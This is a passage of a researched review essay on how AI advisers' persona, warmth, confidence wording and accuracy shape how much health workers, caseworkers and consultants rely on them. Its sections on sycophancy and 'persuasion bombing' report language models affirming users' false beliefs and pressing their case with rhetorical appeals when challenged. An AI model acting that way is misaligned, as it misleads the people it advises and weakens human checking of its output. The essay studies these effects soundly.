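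The article repeats the same coefficients for these two voices in the high-ambiguity tasks, which must be a mistake. They match the low-ambiguity counts exactly. The high-ambiguity counts would give a different coefficient for the official voice and no finite coefficient for the peer-story voice, because every worker accepted its wrong advice. The percentages are therefore a safer guide than the regressions here.

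Each worker gave four verdicts, and a trusting person will tend to be trusting all four times. Wadhwa and colleagues adjusted their standard errors for this. The design also helps, because each worker was supposed to judge each voice once, so the answers within a cell would come from different people. However, the neutral and majority voices received 58 verdicts each and the other two received 64 each, where the design implies 61. This difference is too small to explain the main result.

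A more serious worry is that the questions were few and unevenly spread across the voices. There were only five for each level of ambiguity, so the 11 wrong answers given in the official voice in the low-ambiguity tasks average about two per question. If the official voice happened to get the most obvious mistakes, it would look protective even if it was not, and the statistical models do not adjust for which question was asked. However, the gap appears in two separate sets of questions, so chance would have had to produce the same imbalance twice.

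The scripted replies made the comparison cleaner but less realistic. Workers couldn't ask a follow-up question or ring a colleague, and no mother was waiting. A worker who said she would follow the advice to keep counselling didn't have to show how, and agreeing to "counsel firmly" could mean giving more information about health risks. When Sehgal and colleagues had an actor phone 20 ASHAs and raise objections to contraception, many of the ASHAs answered social worries this way.

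The researchers also did not record workers' own answers first, so the 53% for the neutral bot does not measure deference. Random assignment makes the comparison between voices fairer, since workers who already agreed with the wrong advice should appear under all four. The study took under an hour per person, which is too short to show any effect on skill.

The share of wrong advice may matter most. About half the advice workers saw in the experiment was wrong, compared with about one in 33 answers in ASHABot's pilot. The ASHABot interviews suggest that people who see few mistakes stop looking for them, and official wording that startles workers on the first day may go unnoticed by the hundredth. Wadhwa and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

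### Changing the voice with the situation

They propose varying the voice. A worker who is exploring, or new to the bot, would get peer stories, which encourage her to ask questions. When she asks about doses, supplies or referrals, the bot would switch to the official voice and put the relevant guideline first. They also suggest blends, in which Radhika's story ends with a note that it matches the guidelines.

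The case for keeping some warmth is stronger than it looks from the table, because a bot can't help workers who don't use it. Suppose a bot is right 95 times in 100. At the rates above, workers who asked the peer-story voice 100 questions would follow about 81 right answers and 5 wrong ones. If they disliked the official voice enough to ask it only 50, they would follow about 43 right answers and almost no wrong ones. Whether 38 or so extra right answers are worth four or five extra wrong ones depends on what the workers would have done without the bot and how much harm the mistakes do. The experiment did not measure use, so the drop to 50 questions is invented, but ASHAs did say they could ask the friendly bot about vaginal discharge or family planning, which they were embarrassed to raise with a doctor.

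The researchers report that less experienced ASHAs followed 97.4% of what they read in the peer-story voice. Experienced ASHAs were more sceptical, though the difference was not statistically significant. Giving newcomers peer stories would expose the people least able to spot an error to the least guarded voice. A beginner's casual question can also matter as much as a question about a dose. For example, the false claim about the measles-rubella vaccine could leave a child unprotected, and it might well come up while someone was just exploring.

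The official voice also has limits. It seems to have worked by reminding workers of rules they knew, and every question in the experiment came from their training curriculum. On a subject the training left out, the same wording might only make a mistake sound more authoritative. ASHABot gives some reason to fear this, because it combines a friend's name with the ministry's backing, and its users cited that backing as a reason to believe it. The bot was mostly accurate, so their trust may have been deserved, but their behaviour doesn't suggest that an official connection makes people check more.

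The researchers made up the peers and percentages in Radhika's messages, and told every participant so at the end of the session. A health service could not make such a disclosure after each message, so it would need real colleagues' stories and local figures. Those figures might show that most ASHAs in the block do the wrong thing.

Nobody appears to have tested a bot that switches voices. The most promising part of the proposal may be the plainest, which is showing the guideline itself. An ASHA who can read the passage can compare the answer with it, whichever voice the bot uses. An experiment could add the passage to the answers in all four voices and measure how much of the official voice's advantage remains.

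## Experiments on warmth, confidence and human likeness

The four voices that the Indian health workers judged differed in several ways at once, including name, picture, wording and claimed source. Other researchers have separated these features more, which makes an effect easier to explain, but they have rarely tested frontline workers. Most of their participants were online volunteers answering quiz questions for a few dollars. One team studied management consultants, and the main experiment on warmth had no human users. The language models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones probably make fewer mistakes on the same questions, but people's reactions to a confident sentence are less likely to have changed.

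### Faces, names and voices

The classic test of a human image dates from 2012, when the psychologist Richard Pak and colleagues asked younger and older adults to answer questions about diabetes. Some had no help, some had a computerised decision aid, and some had an aid with a picture of a person. The picture raised trust mainly among the younger adults, but it affected how much both age groups depended on the aid, so a survey of trust alone would have missed most of the effect on the older adults.

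In *Almost Human* (2016), Ewart de Visser and colleagues describe three experiments in which a computer, an avatar or a person gave advice that gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisers fell less as the advice got worse, especially when there was more uncertainty. Such lasting trust is useful if an otherwise sound assistant makes one odd mistake, but if a software update has made the assistant worse, workers start checking its advice later. The differences between the advisers largely disappeared when they made human-like attempts to repair trust. A language model can apologise fluently without a face, so a picture may matter less for a chatbot than it did for the advisers in 2016.

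The effect of a name is harder to isolate. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by other researchers in which an AI system called ShapeBot introduced its reasoning with "I think" or "ShapeBot thinks". Some versions replaced "think" with "know". Both changes affected how much people relied on it. This is evidence that a named assistant's wording matters, but it doesn't show what the name adds.

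The main experiments on confidence, length and warmth all used written text, so they are a poor guide to the effects of a human-sounding voice like Patty's. Even a flat, robotic voice would differ from text, because a worker may not hear "I'm not sure" over a fryer alarm and can't look back at it.

### How sure the adviser sounds

Small changes in wording can have very large effects on reliance. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer after different introductory phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". It was also 68% for "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

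Kim and colleagues tested hedging in a more realistic setting, where people could check the answers. In September 2023, 404 US volunteers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any source they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from "AI System A", which the researchers had adapted from replies that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in July 2023. Half the answers were wrong. In two of the groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

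| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Gave the correct answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Rated the system trustworthy (1–5) | – | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Wanted to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

Compared with the unhedged group, first-person hedges reduced agreement and raised accuracy, and both differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

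Participants' behaviour changed, but their opinions of the system's trustworthiness barely did. Their reports of their own checking were also unreliable. They said they had used the linked sources for about two-thirds of the answers but clicked on a link for only about one-third, though some may have counted reading a link's title as using the source.

The people without AI did best, and they were also quicker than those who saw unhedged answers. Nearly all of them searched the internet, which few of the others did. When Kim and colleagues separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, they estimated that unhedged advice raised accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5% on questions the AI got right, and cut it from 64.7% to 33.0% on questions it got wrong. Right advice therefore gained 10.6 percentage points and wrong advice lost 31.7. If *p* is the share of advice that is right, and people would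 behave the same way at any value of *p*, the advice breaks even when

10.6 × *p* = 31.7 × (1 − *p*)

which gives a *p* of about 0.75. An adviser would have to be right three times in four before these volunteers did better with it than with a search engine. Many frontline workers have no time to search, so the threshold for them would probably be lower.

The first-person hedges also seem to have made people warier of answers without a hedge. When the AI gave a wrong answer without hedging, participants in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. The impersonal hedges did not have this effect. The analysis was exploratory, but the effect could explain why first-person hedges helped more overall.

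These hedges were unrelated to which answers were wrong, and they helped because so many were, so the result doesn't justify hedging at random. By the same estimates, a first-person hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when the AI was wrong. An assistant that is right 95% of the time would therefore slightly lower its users' overall accuracy by hedging this way. Workers might also learn to ignore the hedges. A few of Kim's participants thought they were there to avoid liability or to make the AI appear thoughtful.

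### Longer answers

A useful hedge has to appear when the model is more likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that the models it tested had some information about when they were likely to be wrong but did not convey it. A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, which users don't normally see. The researchers compared these probabilities with the confidence of 301 US volunteers who read the models' explanations. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

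The study measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, using the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, but people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 or 0.60.

In a further experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. With GPT-3.5, for example, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and the model's confidence, in about nine words. People were more confident in the longer answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest version. Ibrahim and colleagues warn in their article on over-reliance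 that users mistake polish for reliability, and the longer explanations may have seemed more polished.

These are measures of belief, but the volunteers with multiple-choice questions also chose an answer themselves. They picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Steyvers and colleagues also used the existing ratings to simulate a system whose wording matched its internal confidence. In the simulation, people's confidence became a better guide to which answers were right, but their own answers did not become more accurate.

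In Kim's study, by contrast, hedges did improve accuracy, probably because participants could look things up when they had doubts, while Steyvers's had only their own knowledge and the model's reply. A warning may therefore save a care assistant from a mistake when she can check Robin's answer against the tablet box in her hand. But a new starter who doubts a cleaning instruction, with no manual and nobody to ask, may replace the adviser's guess with her own.

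### What warmth does to the answers

Confidence and length affect how people receive advice. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) report that warmth can also change the advice itself. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions, by signalling friendliness and trustworthiness.

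The researchers started with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had donated, containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in a warmer style, adding empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings. The researchers instructed it to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same. They then used the rewritten conversations to fine-tune, or further train, five models from 2024. The models ranged from a small version of Meta's Llama to GPT-4o itself. Human raters confirmed that the resulting models seemed warmer.

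The original and warm versions of each model then answered factual questions. The original versions answered 4% to 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. The increases given in the article's abstract are larger, at 10 to 30 points, but the 7.4-point average is a better guide to ordinary questions.

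The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Frontline workers may well write messages like these. A care assistant at the end of a double shift, for example, might tell Robin that she has had an awful night and thinks this tablet is fine to crush.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so the training had not damaged their general abilities. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect to 7.0 points. The researchers also gave three of the models the same training with "cold" replies, which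 were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold and warm replies may have differed in more than warmth, but this is good evidence that further training alone did not cause the effect.

An employer might give an assistant a friendly manner just by writing instructions for an existing model. The researchers tried this with three models. The loss of accuracy was usually smaller and less consistent, but it reached 14 points in one model when users stated false beliefs. The effect may come from human writing, where people who want to be kind often avoid contradicting each other. It may also come from human raters who reward pleasant answers during training. If so, a developer could train a model on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, but it is unknown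 whether this would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

No users took part, so these figures don't show how many of the model's errors a worker would accept. The Indian health workers accepted almost every wrong answer from the friendliest voice, though its messages also cited a colleague. If warmth does make people less guarded, that effect multiplies with the increase in the model's errors. To illustrate with invented acceptance rates, suppose a plain adviser is wrong 10 times in 100 and workers follow half of its wrong answers, making 5 mistakes. If warmth only made workers follow nine-tenths of the wrong answers, they would make 9 mistakes. If it only made the adviser wrong 7 more times in 100, they would make 8 or 9. With both effects, they would make about 15. An employer who tests only the model, or only workers' reactions to scripted replies, would miss much of the increase.

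### Agreeing with workers, and arguing with them

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what the user already believes. It doesn't require a warm persona, since the original models' error rates also rose when users stated a false belief. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because of sycophancy, and Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher cite this as evidence that the problem affects products in use.

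At work, sycophancy makes an assistant's second opinion less useful. A care assistant who asks "May I crush this tablet?" and one who asks "I can crush this, can't I?" need the same answer, but the second is more likely to get a wrong "yes" if she is mistaken. She may then feel that two people have considered the question, when Robin has only repeated her view, and so be less likely to read the label.

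Managers may also get advice that follows business fashion. Fortune (2026) reports on a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona, in which several language models gave guidance on a workplace problem. The models tended to favour the option that best matched current business buzzwords over the one that best suited the situation, a habit the researchers call "trendslop". The researchers compare the models to a junior consultant or a new business graduate, and say that a language model is not a colleague who pushes back. The study concerns strategy, so it is weak evidence about recipes or medicines, but it is more relevant when a restaurant manager asks an assistant how to deal with a struggling employee.

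Steven Randazzo and colleagues observed the opposite in a study of 244 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who used the 2023 version of GPT-4 on business problems. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that when consultants challenged the model's analysis, it argued its case more forcefully instead of reconsidering, with new appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model gave them large amounts of data and analysis they had not requested. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

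A conversational adviser can answer each objection a worker raises, and the worker most likely to object is the careful one. By contrast, a nurse who dismisses a static drug alert may see the same alert tomorrow, but it won't give her new reasons why she is mistaken. Hila Lifshitz, who co-authored the study, told MIT Sloan that the "entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", meaning the practice of relying on a person to check the machine's work.

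That conclusion is too broad for this evidence. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, points out that the model was already old and doubts that the consultants' task had a correct answer. Without one, nobody can tell whether the model was pressuring a consultant who was right or defending a sound analysis. The finding also concerns what the model wrote, and consultants may not have given in to its arguments. A frontline worker with a queue of customers might give in sooner, or ignore a long reply.

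Sycophancy and persuasion bombing can occur in the same system. A model may agree with a belief the user states in her question, then defend its answer when she challenges it later. In both cases, its response doesn't depend enough on whether she is right. An employer could test for this by having staff challenge an assistant's right and wrong answers equally often, then comparing how often it changes each kind. A good assistant would change most of its wrong answers and keep most of its right ones.

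### Whether to give an adviser a persona

The main argument for a persona is that people will use the assistant. Workers can ask a question in their own words, without learning menus or knowing which manual to open. They may also ask questions they would be ashamed to put to a supervisor, as some Indian health workers did. For someone who reads poorly, or reads well only in another language, a spoken conversation may be the only practical way to consult written guidance during a shift. Supporters can also point out that first-person hedges, though they made Kim's volunteers more accurate, made them less willing to use the system again.

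Much of this supports conversation or speech, which an assistant can offer without a persona. A worker with low literacy needs the answer read aloud in her language, and an assistant can do that without having a name, claiming to be her friend or praising her question. A friendly manner might plausibly encourage her to ask more questions, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

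Critics also object to the chat format. Ghosh, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that chatbots usually give one authoritative-sounding reply where a search engine would show several sources to compare. They also think the chat format discourages disagreement, because the model typically ends its reply by offering next steps instead of inviting the user to question what it has written. Older tools left more of the reasoning visible. A spreadsheet, for example, shows its assumptions in its formulas, and its users get some practice in working through the problem.

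They trace the attraction of chatbots back to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early program that imitated a therapist through simple pattern-matching. People felt that it understood them even though they knew it was a program. Telling workers that Robin is only software may therefore do little to weaken the effect of its manner.

Ghosh and colleagues favour tools built for particular tasks. In the nursing home, this could be a searchable list of medicines that clearly marks those staff must not crush. The answer would be the same whether the worker was tired or cheerful. It wouldn't change to match her mistake, and the list couldn't generate arguments against a correct objection. But somebody has to anticipate each question and keep the list up to date, and a worker who can't read the medicine's name can't use it, so she may guess or ask a colleague who is also guessing.

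They criticize general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and explicitly exclude customer-service bots and other conversational agents with a limited domain. Their criticism therefore applies most clearly to a nurse who consults ChatGPT on her own phone. ASHABot, which searches government manuals and reports when it finds no answer, already has some of the qualities they want. The two sides could also agree on a design in which the worker asks her question aloud and the assistant finds the right entry in the list, then shows it or reads it out word for word. This would keep most of the help for people who struggle with text, while giving the model little opportunity to soften the answer or argue for it. It would work less well for questions that no entry covers, which are often the ones a worker most wants to ask a colleague.

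## Los Angeles caseworkers given right and wrong chatbot suggestions

A searchable list works less well when one rule changes the effect of another, as often happens with public benefits. In Los Angeles, caseworkers at nonprofits help people on low incomes find out which benefits they could get and apply for them, including SNAP, the US food benefit formerly called food stamps and known in California as CalFresh. The same client may also need advice on health cover, disability payments or tax credits. Many of these caseworkers use a reference tool that covers nearly 40 programmes and tax credits, according to Nava's *Introducing our pilot with Imagine LA* (2025), and the rules can take years to learn.

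The rules also vary by client. For example, CalFresh clients may deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment only if they are 60 or over or legally disabled. Nonprofit caseworkers only give advice, but they cover more programmes and have less training on SNAP than the government eligibility workers who approve or refuse applications. According to Route Fifty's *Los Angeles turns to AI to give public benefits enrollment a boost* (2025), the caseworkers' feedback on the reference tool suggested a need for a chatbot, because they wanted to answer clients' questions without first searching through documents. Nava, a company that builds technology for public services, made one for them.

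### A test with planted errors

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested how a chatbot's suggestions affect caseworkers' answers. They recruited 125 caseworkers with an average of about four years' experience. Nearly half said they met a question at least once a week that they couldn't answer. Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about CalFresh. The researchers asked them not to use Google, chatbots or other outside help. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggestion for each question, and its text appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it.

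The researchers prepared the chatbot's suggestions in advance, so they could control how many wrong ones each caseworker saw, much as other researchers have planted errors in advice to doctors. One caseworker might see 21 wrong suggestions out of 45, making her chatbot 53% accurate, while another might see none. The researchers and SNAP auditors chose the wrong suggestions from real mistakes by two OpenAI models, picking the most plausible. They based the questions on errors that government agencies often make, so the test was harder than an ordinary day's work.

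| Suggestions | Caseworkers | Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49.0% |
| Low quality | 26 | 53–73% | 57.1% |
| Medium quality | 17 | 80–93% | 73.2% |
| High quality | 51 | 96–100% | 76.3% |

All three kinds of chatbot helped on average, but they also did a good deal of harm that the averages don't show. The next table covers only the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, so it compares results on the same questions.

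| Questions | Correct with no suggestion | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |

Wrong chatbot suggestions cut caseworkers' accuracy on easy questions by approximately two-thirds according to Gosciak and colleagues, or by 60% based on the figures in the table. Most of these caseworkers would have known the answer without a suggestion.

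Carelessness doesn't explain the fall in accuracy. To see who was reading closely, the researchers told participants midway through the test to pick a particular wrong answer, and 37% failed this check. Among those who passed, accuracy on the easy questions fell even further than in the full group, from 78.7% to 23.9%. Caseworkers with suggestions also spent about as long on each question as those without, roughly 37 seconds, though they must have spent some of that time reading the suggestion.

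The figures for easy and hard questions need some caution. The researchers sorted the questions by how well the control group did, so a question could count as easy just because that small group got lucky. This probably makes the unaided score too high on easy questions and too low on hard ones, which exaggerates both the harm on easy questions and the benefit on hard ones. Also, only four easy questions had a wrong suggestion.

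### Too much trust and too little in the same person

The caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. On hard questions, the control group scored 22%, about what they would have got by guessing among four or five options. Caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored 65% on those questions, although they could have scored 100% by copying it.

A simple model accounts for both mistakes. In it, a caseworker adopts the suggestion 55% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise answers as she would have alone. On medium questions, where she gets 53.9% right by herself, the model predicts a score of 79% after a right suggestion and 24% after a wrong one. The actual scores were 79.1% and 22.2%. With the same 55% rate, the model's predictions are within about four points of every other figure in the table. It also predicts a score of 65% on hard questions with a perfect chatbot.

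Caseworkers don't seem to have relied on the chatbot more when they knew less, or when it was right. When Gosciak and colleagues asked them how many of the suggestions had been correct, their estimates barely correlated with the true number (0.04). How often they agreed with the chatbot also didn't change significantly with its quality. It depended much more on the person, since caseworkers who had agreed often so far tended to keep agreeing.

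The model describes a group average, and the totals would be the same if 55% of caseworkers followed every suggestion and the rest followed none. But few were that extreme, and the middle half reported using between 50% and 90% of the suggestions. A caseworker who uses 70% of suggestions and can't tell which are wrong will accept most of the bad ones and reject many of the good ones, so she is both over-reliant and under-reliant.

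It may be unfair to expect caseworkers to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. The study does not mention giving them any feedback on their answers, and without it they could judge a suggestion only by what they already knew. Those whose chatbot made a single mistake saw it at question 43 or 44. In a real office, a caseworker might eventually hear that the agency had refused a client, but she wouldn't hear from a client she had wrongly told not to apply.

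### The "AI underreliance plateau"

Gosciak and colleagues use the term "AI underreliance plateau" for when people consistently perform worse than the AI assisting them. In their data, caseworkers begin to lag behind the chatbot when it is about 80% accurate, and the gap is pronounced above 90%. The researchers think the cause is a lack of trust, and that ignoring right suggestions is a much larger problem than following wrong ones.

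They are right about very good chatbots. The high-quality ones were 98% accurate on average, and caseworkers who used them got about 24 answers in 100 wrong. At most two of those 24 mistakes could have come from a wrong suggestion. With a chatbot that is only 60% accurate, the model above predicts that most mistakes would follow wrong suggestions. Out of 100 answers, about 31 would be mistakes after wrong suggestions and 14 after right ones.

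The word "plateau" is harder to justify, because it implies that caseworkers stop improving even as the chatbot gets better. A straight line fits the results at least as well as the three quality bands do. On that line, caseworkers' accuracy rises by nearly 0.6 points for each extra point of chatbot accuracy, all the way up to 100%. Caseworkers who always adopted a little over half of the chatbot's suggestions would produce such a line, and the gap between them and the chatbot would widen as it improved, even though their behaviour never changed. The results look flatter at the top, but only 17 caseworkers saw the medium-quality chatbots, which is too few to show that the line bends. If there were a true plateau, paying to raise the chatbot's accuracy from 90% to 98% would be a waste of money, but on the straight line it would prevent four or five caseworker mistakes in every 100 answers.

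### How accurate the advice has to be

The figures also show how good a chatbot must be before it helps. As before, let *p* be the share of its advice that is right. Let *c* be the caseworker's accuracy alone, *r* her accuracy after a right suggestion and *w* her accuracy after a wrong one. With the chatbot, her average accuracy is

*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*

The chatbot helps if this is greater than *c*. Provided that *r* is greater than *w*, that happens when

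*p* > (*c* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*)

The threshold for all 35 questions together is (38.0 − 18.5) / (72.9 − 18.5), or 36%. It is 17% for hard questions, 56% for medium ones and 81% for easy ones. A chatbot that was right 75% of the time would therefore help caseworkers a lot with hard questions and hinder them slightly with easy ones. However, chance in how the questions were sorted by difficulty probably makes the threshold for easy questions look too high.

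Each threshold is close to the caseworkers' own accuracy on the same questions, as expected if they adopt a share *q* of suggestions regardless of quality. In that case, *r* is *q* + (1 − *q*) × *c* and *w* is (1 − *q*) × *c*. The fraction then has *q* × *c* on top and *q* on the bottom, so the condition reduces to *p* > *c*. People who can't tell good advice from bad gain from an adviser who is more accurate than they are and lose from a less accurate one. How often they follow the advice affects only the size of the gain or loss. The threshold of about 75% for Kim's volunteers also fits, since they scored 74% without AI.

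The formula assumes that wrong suggestions are spread evenly over the questions, but in practice they may cluster on hard ones. The researchers ended up with wrong suggestions for only 35 of the 89 questions in the study, and 20 of those were hard. A wrong suggestion does little damage on a question the caseworker would probably have got wrong anyway, but clustering also means fewer right suggestions on the questions where they would help most. Based on the figures in the table, a chatbot that is 85% accurate on a test with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions would raise caseworkers' accuracy by about 19 points whether its errors were evenly spread or all on hard questions. On the easy questions alone, the gain would be 2 points if the errors were evenly spread and 10 points if they were all on hard questions.

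### The case for deferring

These results suggest that deference is often reasonable. A caseworker who would answer 49% of questions correctly alone, and can't tell which suggestions are wrong, does best to follow all of them if the chatbot is more than 49% accurate. Even the worst chatbot in the experiment was more accurate than that. A caseworker who copied a 98% accurate chatbot would accept all its errors, which looks like complete over-reliance, but would still give far better advice than a colleague who thought hard about each question.

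This argument only works if caseworkers know that the chatbot is more accurate, and these caseworkers didn't. Their employer could run a test like this one and tell them the result. Gosciak and colleagues suggest something similar, along with showing quotations from the official rules. They are more doubtful about general warnings that the chatbot may be wrong, since these may also make people less willing to accept its right answers.

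A caseworker's accuracy also varies from question to question. Someone who gets 95% of student eligibility questions right shouldn't defer on them to a chatbot that gets 85% right, even if it is more accurate on everything else. But to do this she has to know which questions she is good at, and the experiment gives little sign that caseworkers know this, because they adopted suggestions about as often on easy questions as on hard ones.

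Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If a caseworker wrongly tells a family that they may qualify, the family wastes time on an application that the agency refuses. If she wrongly tells them that they don't qualify, they may never apply, and nobody will correct her. A chatbot that made fewer mistakes than the caseworker could still do more harm if more of its mistakes were of the second kind. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that for questions with serious consequences, such as eligibility, perhaps caseworkers shouldn't use a chatbot at all and should properly check what they tell clients. That is good advice if they have time to check, but otherwise they will fall back on memory, which was right about half the time on this test.

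The test probably makes deferring to a chatbot look better than it would be in an office. Caseworkers said that only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. They would presumably do better than 49% on familiar questions, and better still if they could use Google and ask a colleague. A chatbot would therefore have to be more accurate to be worth following.

### Fourteen weeks with a real chatbot

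Nava's chatbot answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly. When Gosciak and colleagues removed the answer options and asked open questions, as a caseworker would, it answered 76% correctly. Many of its failures gave minor details without answering the question. A caseworker might notice that such an answer was useless, but the planted errors were chosen for being plausible.

The real chatbot also gives caseworkers more evidence for judging its answers than the experiment did. According to Nava's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot*, it draws only on the official documents that caseworkers train with, and its developers instruct it to say so when it can't find an answer there. Below each answer, it shows quotations from the documents with links to the originals. The language model picks out the relevant paragraphs, and ordinary software copies the quotations from them,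 so the model can't invent a quotation. It can still choose the wrong paragraph or summarise the right one badly.

The suggestions in the experiment did not include quotations, and the researchers are still studying whether quotations make caseworkers more accurate. One caseworker told Nava that she liked the chatbot because "it gives you the source of where you're getting the info from". People can find a source reassuring without opening it, as Kim's volunteers often did.

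Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, describe a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. The chatbot was optional. About 65% of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 questions or requests each, about one a week. Use declined over time. It was higher at sites that took an active part in training and where colleagues encouraged each other, and at sites that dealt with new clients quickly rather than supporting the same people long term.

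Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives reasons for the low use. Some caseworkers checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the tool existed. Others felt they already knew the answer, or usually went straight to official websites. The chatbot couldn't list nearby shelters or hotlines, which clients often need more urgently than an explanation of the rules. Caseworkers also worried about passing on outdated rules and wanted to see when each answer had last been updated. This distrust is sensible, since recent federal legislation has removed SNAP eligibility from many immigrant groups, and a chatbot relying on last year's manual would get those cases wrong.

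Those who used it liked getting an answer in seconds while the client was still in the office. They also used it to double-check steps and documents before advising a client. When asked the standard survey question of whether they would recommend it to colleagues, 40% of respondents were enthusiastic, and the overall score implies that about 29% were unenthusiastic.

Chen and colleagues report that the chatbot improves accuracy by an estimated 40%. The figure appears to come from the experiment, not the pilot, and to be a relative increase, from 49% to about 69%, rather than a rise of 40 percentage points. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* attributes it to the experiment and the pilot together, and adds that the chatbot reduced the effort of learning the rules, though Chen and colleagues call the evidence on that inconclusive. They also say that newer staff benefit most, but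 the published experiment doesn't report a separate effect for them, and years of experience barely predicted how well caseworkers did.

The pilot suggests that the harm on easy questions may be rarer in practice than in the experiment, where a suggestion appeared whether or not the caseworker wanted one. Caseworkers who feel sure of an answer often don't open the chatbot, so they don't see a wrong suggestion. But a caseworker who has the right answer and uses the chatbot to double-check it may still abandon that answer.

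Neither the experiment nor the pilot provides much evidence about personas. The experiment's suggestions were text with no distinct character. Nava mostly calls its tool an assistive chatbot, though one picture caption calls it "our Navagator chatbot". A friendlier manner might lead caseworkers to adopt a larger share of a chatbot's suggestions. If they still couldn't tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones, the friendlier manner would make an accurate chatbot more useful and an inaccurate one more harmful.

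Nobody tested what the caseworkers knew afterwards, either. As the test went on, those with suggestions became slightly more accurate, while the control group became less accurate. The group with suggestions may have been learning the rules, but they had a suggestion on every question, so they may just have tired less quickly or got better at using the chatbot.

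## Clinic staff in Kenya and Nigeria with an AI second opinion

The Los Angeles caseworkers saw a suggestion with every question, so none of them recorded what they would have answered without it. In two projects in Kenya and Nigeria, health workers write down their own view of a patient before an AI system comments on it. A long series of these drafts might show whether a worker is learning.

The Kenyan system, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree.

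### A check that follows the draft

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works. The officer fills in the usual fields of the patient's electronic record, including the complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. When she clicks out of a field, the software sends what she has written so far to GPT-4o, with instructions that cover Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own practice. The reply takes under three seconds on average. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that she can open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a safety-critical problem, and she must acknowledge it before continuing. She can then change her entry, which triggers another check, or leave it as it is.

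A chatbot such as ASHABot may answer a question before the worker has thought about it, whereas AI Consult comments on a diagnosis only after the officer has entered one. Researchers have tested making people commit to an answer first as a safeguard in its own right. AI Consult's check also runs automatically. In an earlier version, from February 2024, officers had to press a button for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. An automatic check can catch mistakes that an officer feels too sure about to query.

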